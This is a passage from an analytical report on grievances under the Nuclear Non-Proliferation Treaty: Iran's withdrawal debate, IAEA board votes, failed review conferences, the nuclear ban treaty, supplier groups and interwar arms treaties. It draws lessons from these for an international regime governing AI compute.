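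The reported arguments for withdrawal in 2026 rest almost entirely on the attacks, continuing threats and American economic pressure. Ebrahim Rezaei, the parliamentary committee's spokesman, wrote in March that the treaty had not benefited Iran. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, attributes the calls for withdrawal to a crisis of confidence in safeguards after the strikes. Short news reports may leave out other arguments, and Iranian diplomats have long criticised the five nuclear-weapon states. But those states' privileges did not change in 2025 or 2026, so they do not explain why the debate intensified then.

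The NPT does not protect its members' nuclear sites from attack. Iran can still reasonably feel cheated, because it had accepted inspections meant to reassure other countries and was then attacked by the United States, a nuclear-weapon state, and Israel, which had never joined the treaty. That complaint is about fairness, but not about the treaty's division between nuclear-weapon states and other members, because disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states would not have stopped Israel from bombing Natanz with conventional weapons.

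A government that declares its large data centres also shows its rivals what to bomb, so a compute regime might need a promise not to attack inspected sites. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Iran has raised a related fear with the IAEA. After the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential.

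The attacks do not excuse all of Iran's conduct, however. After the board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesman blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain the missing inspections at the bombed sites, but they cannot explain the board's finding of 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started. The 2026 referral also concerned a much older investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

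### Fairness as an excuse, and as a way to win votes

The captured recordings from Iraq largely support the sceptics' charge that violators use complaints of unfairness as a pretext. The timing of Iran's complaints offers the charge some support. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad denounced "nuclear apartheid" at the United Nations in September 2005, three years after Iran's secret plants were exposed and a week before the board's first finding against it. But Iran did not invent the grievance after being caught. It had complained since the 1980s that the United States pressed suppliers not to sell it nuclear technology.

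Even an insincere complaint could do damage if other governments share it and treat the violator leniently. Votes on the IAEA's 35-member board are a rough test of whether this happens.

| Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea reported to the Security Council, February 2003 | 31 | 0 | 2 |
| Iran in non-compliance, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Iran reported to the Security Council, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
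| Syria in non-compliance and reported, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| Iran in non-compliance, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Iran reported to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Iran has had more support than North Korea. Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, all critics of the treaty's inequality, abstained in September 2005. The following February, the resolution's sponsors won Egypt's vote by accepting a one-sentence reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, an indirect criticism of Israel's arsenal. The grievance over Israel therefore made enforcement harder, but this concession was enough to overcome it.

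Brazil went further in 2010. It and Turkey negotiated a fuel exchange with Iran, and when the United States still pressed for sanctions, both countries voted against them in the Security Council. This is the best case for the view that unfairness weakens enforcement. But Brazil also had its own enrichment plants to protect, and Turkey traded heavily with neighbouring Iran. The council adopted the sanctions anyway, by 12 votes to 2.

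Punishment depended on the permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto a resolution, and not on the size of the majority on the board. North Korea had no defenders on the board in 2003 but escaped sanctions for more than three years. Iran had many sympathisers but suffered some of the heaviest sanctions ever imposed on a treaty member. Russia and China accepted sanctions on Iran from 2006 to 2010. When Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 deal to restore those sanctions in September 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise them, although the NPT's unequal rules disadvantage neither country.

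Four more board members voted against Iran in September 2026 than in June 2025, even though the attacks on Iran should have increased sympathy for it, since any country with a nuclear industry can imagine its own inspected sites being bombed. The comparison is imperfect, because the board's membership changes every year and inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for more than a year by the second vote. At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Russia and China could still veto any new Security Council sanctions.

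## Review conference failures and the nuclear ban treaty

Most of the members that resent the NPT have neither cheated nor tried to leave. They protest at its review conferences, and in 2017 many of them negotiated a second treaty, which bans nuclear weapons for everyone.

A review conference lasts about four weeks. Members try to agree on a final document that judges how well they have carried out the treaty and sets out further steps. By custom they adopt it only by consensus, so a single government can block it. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, but members have never adopted a final document that way.

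### Eleven conferences since 1975

The membership figures in this table come from *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a paper by the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. The kinds of agreement follow *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

| Year | Members | Agreed final document? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 91 | Yes, with national reservations attached | Disarmament, access to technology |
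| 1980 | 109 | No | Disarmament |
| 1985 | 131 | Yes, with the disagreement written into it | A nuclear test ban |
| 1990 | 140 | No | A nuclear test ban |
| 1995 | 178 | No, but a package of decisions that included indefinite extension | The review of the previous five years |
| 2000 | 187 | Yes | Disarmament, settled by compromise |
| 2005 | 188 | No | Whether the disarmament promises of 2000 still counted |
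| 2010 | 189 | Yes, for the action plan only | The review of the previous five years |
| 2015 | 190 | No | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | 191 | No | The Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russia occupies |
| 2026 | 191 | No | Iran |

The 2000 review conference is the only one where members agreed on both a review of the past and a plan for the future. The plan contained 13 steps towards disarmament, which several nuclear-weapon states had rejected by the next conference.

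The early failures were mostly about Article VI. In 1980 the non-aligned members and the nuclear-weapon states could not agree on disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute. In 1990 Mexico held out for progress on a test ban. In 2005 members spent almost three weeks arguing about procedure. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy reported that Egypt blocked a draft agenda because the draft did not mention the promises made in 2000.

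However, progress on disarmament does not predict conference results very well. The 1985 conference succeeded even though, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out, arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The 1990 conference failed less than three years after Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. The linkage hypothesis fits the 2010 conference better, because members reached agreement weeks after the two countries signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range weapons.

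No single explanation fits all eleven review conferences. Chatham House credits the 1985 result to American and Soviet cooperation, as Coe and Vaynman's cartel theory would predict. But the 1990 conference failed even though the two powers were on better terms than they had been for decades.

Failed conferences did not deter governments from joining the treaty either. It gained 22 members in the five years after the 1980 failure and 38 in the five years after the 1990 one.

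### How the May 2026 conference ended

The conference opened in New York on 27 April, while the United States and Iran were in conflict. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated Iran for a largely ceremonial vice-presidency, and the United States objected at length on the first day. Iran got the post, but four states formally dissociated themselves from its election. The United Arab Emirates was the last to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), a transcript of the final morning.

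The conference president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated his 13-page first draft early to leave time for bargaining. The last draft was eight pages long. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the final day (Elbahtimy, 2026), Viet's cuts on the last night included the paragraph on North Korea, a paragraph on keeping nuclear weapons on an ally's territory, and the reference to the IAEA's safety principles for the occupied Ukrainian power station.

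Only paragraph 15 was still in brackets, which mark text that members have not agreed on. It called for a prompt return to compliance with safeguards and ended by emphasising that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids every non-nuclear-weapon state from acquiring them, so the argument was mainly about whether to single out Iran.

Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on the sentence (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on inspected Iranian sites.

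Viet could have put the draft to a decision and made one of the two governments block it in public. Instead, saying he wanted to stay neutral, he announced on the afternoon of 22 May that the conference could not agree, so no delegation had to vote or formally object. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members "hostage". It was the third review conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before.

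The United States then tried to save one section, on improving the review process, by having members adopt it separately. Russia and China refused, and so did Iran, according to Chatham House. The section would have required the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss reports on their own conduct with the other members. In the last draft, Viet had already weakened this requirement to a private session, and only for the next five-year cycle.

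The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over Iran and Ukraine, but Flatoff and Kimball describe them working together on Article VI to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. According to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), they would not even promise to pursue discussions on an "urgent" basis, and the draft ended up calling for "constructive dialogue". An InDepthNews commentary (2026) quotes the American closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

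The United States wanted to delete the draft's support for the test-ban treaty, but a large majority kept it in.

### Who blocked the last three conferences

The dispute at the 2015 review conference was over how to convene a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was over Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia power station in Ukraine. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

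The Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* names the American, British and Canadian delegations as the blockers in 2015, and Russia alone in 2022. Three of these countries are nuclear-weapon states and Canada is under American nuclear protection, so none was among the members with the strongest complaint about the treaty's two classes. In 2026, one of the two governments that could not agree was again a nuclear-weapon state.

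Governments that wanted disarmament were unhappy with the drafts but mostly did not oppose them. Sixty-five states without nuclear weapons said in 2022 that the text fell "dramatically short of advancing nuclear disarmament", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The World's Most Important Nuclear Treaty Faces New Threats, Familiar Failures*. None of them openly opposed its adoption. After the 2026 conference, the New Agenda Coalition, which includes Brazil and Egypt, complained that many states without nuclear weapons had been flexible but that the nuclear-weapon states had not been flexible enough.

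This is fairly strong evidence against blaming the recent failures on resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states. The regional quarrels still involved complaints about unequal treatment, though not about Article VI. The 1995 resolution that helped persuade Arab governments to accept indefinite extension had produced no Middle East zone after 20 years. Iran objected that the draft criticised its conduct and no longer condemned the bombing of its inspected sites.

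The other effect is on how hard members try. Elbahtimy found "widespread indifference" to the final 2026 draft among the treaty's traditional supporters, because it had lost so much of its content. This is the half-hearted support that Tannenwald expects from aggrieved members. If many governments had badly wanted the document, they could have pressed Viet to put it to a decision, or Washington and Tehran to give way. Their indifference made failure easier to accept but did not create the deadlock.

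A compute regime that revised its limits by consensus would have the same weakness. Two members at war could block a revision that had nothing to do with their war, even if the other members thought the rules were fair. Majority voting would avoid this, but the United States and China might refuse to join a regime in which others could outvote them.

### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone

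The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came out of frustration with Article VI. From 2013, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, and Austria then drew up a "Humanitarian Pledge" to fill the gap in international law on prohibiting the weapons. By the end of the failed 2015 review conference, 107 states had endorsed it, according to a campaigner cited in an article carried by Common Dreams (2015). Supporters then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

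The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the negotiations. On 7 July 2017, the participating states adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another state station them on their territory, or help anyone else do these things. A nuclear-armed state can join but must destroy its arsenal by a fixed deadline under international verification. No member gets special status for having acquired nuclear weapons before a certain date.

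The ban treaty works alongside the NPT. Its preamble describes the NPT as a cornerstone of disarmament and nonproliferation. Members must keep at least the safeguards they already had, including any Additional Protocol, but those without a protocol need not adopt one. Withdrawal takes twelve months, compared with three under the NPT, and cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict.

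By the end of September 2025, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 were full parties. None of the parties has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Many of the 122 governments that voted for the text had not joined. Of these, Brazil had signed but not ratified, and Switzerland, Egypt and Iran had not signed.

No state has left the NPT because it joined the ban treaty. This is the clearest sign that states can object to the NPT's inequality and still stay in it, but joining the ban treaty required little of most parties. They had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so the new treaty is shallow for them in Downs and colleagues' terms. It would be deep for Japan or Germany, which rely on American nuclear weapons and have not joined.

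The ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported.

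The ban treaty's members did in five days what the NPT's members had failed to do in four weeks that spring. Much of the difference arose because only states that already rejected nuclear weapons had joined the ban treaty. Even so, they could not agree on how to pay for the help they had promised.

### What discontent costs without withdrawals

If aggrieved members stay but withhold support, the damage should appear in inspections, export rules and enforcement.

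The Additional Protocol is the measure for inspections. *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (CSSS/JMCNS, 2019) explains that ordinary safeguards concentrated on material and plants that governments had declared. Under a protocol, a government must also report on work such as uranium mining and waste handling, and inspectors can take environmental samples anywhere in the country and visit other places to resolve inconsistencies. The 144 states with a protocol in force include the five nuclear-weapon states, which accepted theirs voluntarily, and India, which is not an NPT member. That leaves close to 50 non-nuclear-weapon states without one.

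Most of those 50 have little or no nuclear industry, so the gap matters mainly in a few countries. Their reasons differ:

- Brazil links its refusal to the nuclear powers' failure to disarm.
- Egypt, which is building its first nuclear power station, objects to accepting more inspection while Israel stays outside the treaty.
- Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has applied it only when that suited its negotiations over sanctions.

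Of these, only Brazil's is a complaint about the treaty's two classes of states. The loudest critics of inequality also do not generally refuse inspection. Austria, which led the campaign for the ban treaty, has a protocol in force, as do most of Brazil's partners in the New Agenda Coalition. Adoption continued through the three failed conferences, rising from about 127 states at the end of 2015 to 144 now. Resentment has probably kept a few important countries from accepting closer inspection, but it has not stopped other states from adopting the protocol.

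The clearest damage was to export rules. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters met secretly in London to coordinate their sales. Non-aligned governments suspected a conspiracy to deny them the technology that Article IV promised. The exporters published guidelines in 1978 and hardly changed them until 1991. CSSS/JMCNS attribute the delay to political sensitivity about accusations that the group was discriminatory and violated Article IV. Meanwhile, Iraq used engineering firms in Germany and elsewhere, some with no nuclear experience, to make parts for its secret programme.

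The critics' resentment helped delay new rules for 13 years, although the critics had no power to veto them. Two other causes were the exporters' competition for sales and the United States' quarrel with its allies over reprocessing. The exporters tightened the rules within about a year of inspectors uncovering Iraq's programme.

The many abstentions in the IAEA board's votes on Iran suggest weak support for penalties, as does the Non-Aligned Movement's nomination of Iran as vice-president after the board had found it in non-compliance. After North Korea's departure, Western governments proposed rules to discourage withdrawal, such as requiring a departing state to return imported nuclear equipment. Members have discussed such ideas at several conferences without adopting a binding rule. Governments that resent the treaty have a reason to resist these rules, since they would weaken those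 governments' threat to leave.

### A safety valve or slow decay

Michal Smetana and Joseph O'Mahoney argued in *NPT as an antifragile system* (2022) that conflict has made the regime stronger. "Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that benefit from shocks. On this view, experts who have predicted the treaty's collapse since the 1970s mistook disputes among its members for signs of weakness. Members have less reason to leave if they can denounce the nuclear powers in public or write a treaty of their own, and crises push governments to repair the rules, as they did after India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme.

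The history supports the part of the argument about repairs. But India's test and Iraq's cheating were proliferation shocks, and powerful states responded because they were frightened. Protest over Article VI has mostly produced promises, such as the 13 steps of 2000 and the 64-point action plan of 2010, which the nuclear-weapon states have largely not carried out. No one can know whether any ban-treaty member would have left the NPT without another outlet, and most would have gained nothing by leaving.

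*A Broken Bargain?* (2026), by the British disarmament think tank BASIC, is more pessimistic. It argues that governments now treat nonproliferation and disarmament as separate duties, so the treaty keeps its legal force but loses legitimacy. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and all the nuclear-armed states are modernising their weapons. Elbahtimy likewise thinks that a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued acceptance and investment, and he rejects the view that final documents do not matter because the treaty's technical work carries on without them.

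High membership can hide a loss of interest. Only about 130 of the 191 members took part in the 2026 conference. But many also stayed away from the first one, in 1975, and some small states may not have had diplomats to spare.

So far, protocols have spread, and Iran lost votes on the IAEA's board between June 2025 and September 2026. This is slight evidence against the idea that resentment is eroding members' cooperation, which should lead fewer of them to accept protocols and vote against violators. A decline in cooperation is easier to see in the making of new rules. Members have agreed no major addition to inspections since 1997, and the nuclear-weapon states, whose cooperation produced the earlier reforms, now block each other's proposals.

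Iran is the current test of whether a shock can still lead to better inspection rules. The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol about six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme. Inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium in June 2025, and the treaty's members have not yet agreed on any new inspection rule in response. Their next review conference is in 2031. The Netherlands proposed holding it in 2030, but that did not get consensus either.

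## Export-control groups that later admitted their targets

A government that others have denied a technology may hold a grudge long after the rules change, or drop it once they offer something better. Supplier groups, the informal clubs of exporting states, provide some evidence on this because they have admitted several countries that exporters once shut out. Four such groups operate today:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members. It covers nuclear material and equipment, as well as industrial goods such as certain pumps and lasers that could serve a weapons programme.
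- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) set up in 1987, has 35 members. It is strictest about rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.
- The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its 42 countries and the European Union control ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons.
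- The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 members. It covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses.

None of the four groups is based on a treaty. Members agree by consensus on a list of items to control, and each government decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members also tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a rejected buyer to get the item from another member. Reitmann (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the nuclear group does not check whether its members apply the rules.

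Exporters once denied sensitive technology to every country in this table, though not always through the group it later joined. The dates for the nuclear and missile groups come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page and the MTCR's list.

| Country | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1994 | 1993 | 1993 | 1996 |
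| Brazil | 1996 | 1995 | No | No |
| South Africa | 1995 | 1995 | No | By 2006 |
| Russia | Founder, as the Soviet Union | 1995 | No | 1996 |
| China | 2004 | No, but agreed in 1992 to follow its rules | No | No |
| India | No, but exempt from its main rule since 2008 | 2016 | 2018 | 2017 |

Some of these countries now help run the controls. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told the NPT review conference that only Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group since the previous conference in 2022. Chairing the group goes beyond compliance to active support. Yet Brazil chaired it while still refusing the Additional Protocol, so its cooperation on exports has not ended its grievance about inspections.

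### India and the four groups

Seven exporters founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Since 1992, the group has required most buyers to accept full safeguards. India refused, which shut it out of most nuclear trade.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear cooperation, and the United States spent three years seeking an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India offered in return: to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept safeguards and an Additional Protocol for the civilian plants, continue its testing moratorium, and align its export controls with the group's. India did not have to join the NPT or stop making bombs.

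Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and three other members led calls for a clause ending trade if India tested again. India objected, and the final text requires members only to consult. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, one diplomat said that the decision met with silence and that many members had felt American pressure. Singh welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". But India had not dropped its older complaint. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008), issued during the negotiations, still called for the "non-discriminatory" elimination of nuclear weapons.

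India then sought full membership. The group reached no decision at its June 2016 meeting (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*, 2016). Three days later India joined the MTCR. The Quint noted that Italy had opposed India's entry the year before, while the two countries were quarrelling over Italian marines whom India accused of killing two fishermen. The Wassenaar Arrangement admitted India in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018.

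China's veto explains most of the difference. All four groups decide by consensus, but China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it has blocked India's admission at Pakistan's request, according to Business Standard's *India becomes member of Australia Group* (2018). Some members also object on principle to admitting a nuclear-armed state that has not joined the NPT, as Reitmann describes. In June 2026 India was still gathering statements of support, most recently from Slovakia (The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*).

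### Why a former target might join

Access to technology was important to India in 2008. WorldECR's *Wassenaar Arrangement admits India as a member* (2017) reported that membership should make high-technology deals easier. The MTCR says that joining gives no country a right to buy anything, but membership can remove obstacles. India and Russia kept the range of their jointly built BrahMos missile just under 300 kilometres until India joined the MTCR, then extended it.

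Access is a weaker explanation for India's continuing campaign to join the nuclear group, because the exemption already allows most of the trade India wants. Status probably matters more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) suggests that India may have joined the MTCR partly to make its own long-range missiles look legitimate. India also has a practical reason to want a vote on the nuclear group's rules. World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* reports that when the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011, Indian opposition parties and media complained that it was taking back part of the exemption.

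A country's interests also change when it becomes an exporter. Argentina and Brazil could enrich uranium before they joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so being denied foreign technology hurt them less than it once had, and they had their own technology to protect. Export-control groups want such countries as members because an exporter that ignores the rules can undermine the controls. By the same logic, China might take more interest in controlling the spread of AI chips once it could make the best ones itself.

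Agreement with a group's aim is the hardest motive to establish. *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, calls the group "indispensable", but India was already a member when it was published. India has also applied the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules for years without being admitted. This seems to be better evidence of agreement, but India's exemption depends on its commitment to apply those rules.

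### The bias in who gets in

The groups admit countries that have already changed their behaviour, so their membership lists leave out most of the cases in which resentment lasted. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* records that Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile and that Brazil and South Africa shelved or eliminated missile or space-rocket programmes. No group has admitted Iran or North Korea. Pakistan is also outside all four, but it wants to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so its absence is not evidence of resentment.

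The prospect of admission can change behaviour. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of entering the Missile Technology Control Regime. This bias affects India's case less, because India kept its bombs and missiles and the members changed their policy. Washington wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, which had little to do with whether India had forgiven the countries that had targeted it.

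### From American secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The supplier groups mostly expanded an existing arrangement. Chip controls and a safety-based compute regime would be two separate arrangements, so they more closely resemble cases in which a broader agreement followed an earlier policy of denial.

The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the sharing of nuclear weapons information even with Britain and Canada, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain's government was angry and built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union first tested one. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to promote peaceful nuclear technology, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and the agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957.

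By then secrecy had failed to preserve the American monopoly, and other countries could compete to supply reactors. The United States appeased a resentful Britain with a 1958 agreement that restored cooperation on weapons. India still had a grievance when it joined the IAEA. At the 1956 conference on the agency's statute, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha had objected that safeguards would fall on countries that needed help and not on those that already had the bomb. Sharing technology won support for the IAEA, but it also spread material that could serve a weapons programme, including the American heavy water that India used for its 1974 test.

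### The Australia Group and the chemical weapons treaty

The Australia Group's controls came before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members and entered into force in 1997. In 1989 a British minister described the controls as something Western countries were doing "pending the conclusion of such a convention" (Hansard's *Chemical weapons control*).

Developing countries wanted the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade in chemicals. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists a joint paper on economic and technological development from twelve of them, including China, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan. In August 1992, the Australia Group promised to review its restrictions with the aim of removing them for treaty members in full compliance. A September 1993 editorial, *The Australia Group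 and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the group a "stop-gap" and warned that even compliant states would see it as discriminatory, since it had no African member and only one each from Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America.

The Australia Group kept its export controls and was still updating its lists in June (Australia Group, 2026). Its members argue that licensing exports helps them comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. Iran and other non-aligned states continued to complain about the controls after the treaty took effect. But all of the twelve countries behind the 1992 paper except Egypt joined the treaty, and Mexico and India later joined the Australia Group as well.

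This is good evidence that resentment of export controls need not prevent a broader agreement, although the treaty's equal terms probably made it easier to accept. Work on the earlier controls also helped in drafting the treaty. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* recounts that Bob Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, wrote the group's first list of chemicals and later drafted the treaty's technical annexes. The definitions that American officials have written for advanced chips could be similarly useful to a compute regime.

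### CoCom and its successor

CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, began restricting sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc in 1950 and soon extended the restrictions to China. It was meant to preserve a military advantage over rivals, which makes it the closest of these precedents to chip controls. Members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russia helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement two years later.

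Russia's new government wanted Western trade and a place among the leading exporters, while the United States wanted Russia to restrain its arms sales. In 1995 Russia promised to make no new arms deals with Iran. Resentment of CoCom therefore eased partly because Russia gained something in return and partly because the embargo had ended. The settlement was fragile. Russia renounced the promise in 2000, and since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Western officials have accused it of blocking additions to the Wassenaar list. Reitmann reports a similar problem in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members share less information as relations between them worsen.

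China is still outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, but in 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution against undue restrictions on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. Reitmann notes that the Secretary-General's 2022 report on the subject contained no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. China still has a grievance over export controls decades after CoCom ended, but this did not keep it from joining the nuclear group.

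While CoCom was restricting its imports, the Soviet Union joined the IAEA, drafted the NPT with the United States and helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government can evidently work with a rival against a shared danger while that rival denies it technology. But the Soviet Union was a nuclear power, and the treaty let it keep its weapons. China might expect a comparable position in any agreement on AI computing.

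## Other arms treaties, equal and unequal

The NPT has lasted for more than half a century, so studying it alone risks survivorship bias. Unequal treaties that collapsed get less attention, and someone who generalises from the NPT may conclude that states will tolerate almost any inequality. To avoid this, the comparison has to include treaties chosen for their rules, regardless of whether they lasted.

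A reasonable comparison is between two unequal treaties from the years between the world wars, the Treaty of Versailles and the Washington naval treaty, and two equal ones from the late twentieth century, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Treaty of Versailles and the Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors wide powers, while the other two provided for no inspectors.

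### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The 1919 peace treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and the general staff, and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. The limits had no end date, and the Allies excluded Germany from the conference that wrote them. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, argues that disarming Germany had not been an Allied war aim. He traces the policy to British electoral politics, since Lloyd George was campaigning to abolish Britain's conscript army and a disarmed Germany would let him bring the troops home.

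The arms clauses, as printed in Harvard Law School's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, present German disarmament as a first step that would make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". The German delegation offered to accept the clauses' main ideas if Germany could join the League of Nations at once and other states abolished conscription within two years. The Allies replied that Germany must disarm first and unconditionally, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. As in the NPT, only the weaker side's duties had deadlines.

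Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and Germany had to pay for them. The costs listed in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* add up to about 28.8 million gold marks. Germany still evaded the limits, under democratic governments as well as under Hitler. It trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union and designed submarines through a firm in the Netherlands. Tanner points out that the Allied controls did not cover military spending, so Germany could invest heavily in weapons research.

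The Allies had to act together to impose penalties, but they disagreed about what the limits were for. France wanted protection from Germany, while Britain and the United States wanted to bring their soldiers home. The Allies withdrew the last inspectors in January 1927. After that, the League's council could order an investigation by majority vote, but the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)* records that the council never used this power on Germany.

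In December 1932 the other powers accepted Germany's claim to "equality" in armaments. Hitler became chancellor the next month. On 16 March 1935 he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, when the treaty allowed ten. In his proclamation, carried in UPI's *Hitler orders military conscription in Germany* (1935), he argued that Germany had done its duty and had a right to expect others to disarm too. The League's council condemned him and did nothing more. In June, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's.

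Germans of nearly every party resented the Treaty of Versailles, and their resentment probably explains much of Germany's evasion of it in the 1920s. It explains Hitler's violations less well. The other powers had conceded equal rights to Germany in principle before he took office, and most historians think he wanted conquest and used equal rights as a convenient argument.

### The naval ratios of 1922

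The Washington naval treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (FCDO 1924). The ratio for the United States, the British Empire and Japan was therefore 5:5:3. The treaty set no penalties, and the navies monitored each other through attachés and published budgets.

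Japan's navy had asked for 70 per cent of the American total and got 60. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 1.5 times the size of the defender's. The American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent, just short of that margin, but was 1.67 times the size at 60 per cent. The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty permitted. The ratio therefore mattered to Japanese officers for defence as well as honour.

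Japan's government accepted it anyway, mainly because most Japanese leaders valued a place among the great powers more than extra ships, according to *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025). The government was also short of money. Before the conference, Japan had been planning a fleet of eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, none more than eight years old, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022). Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, pointed out that only the United States could lend Japan money. Armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930. Japan also got a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

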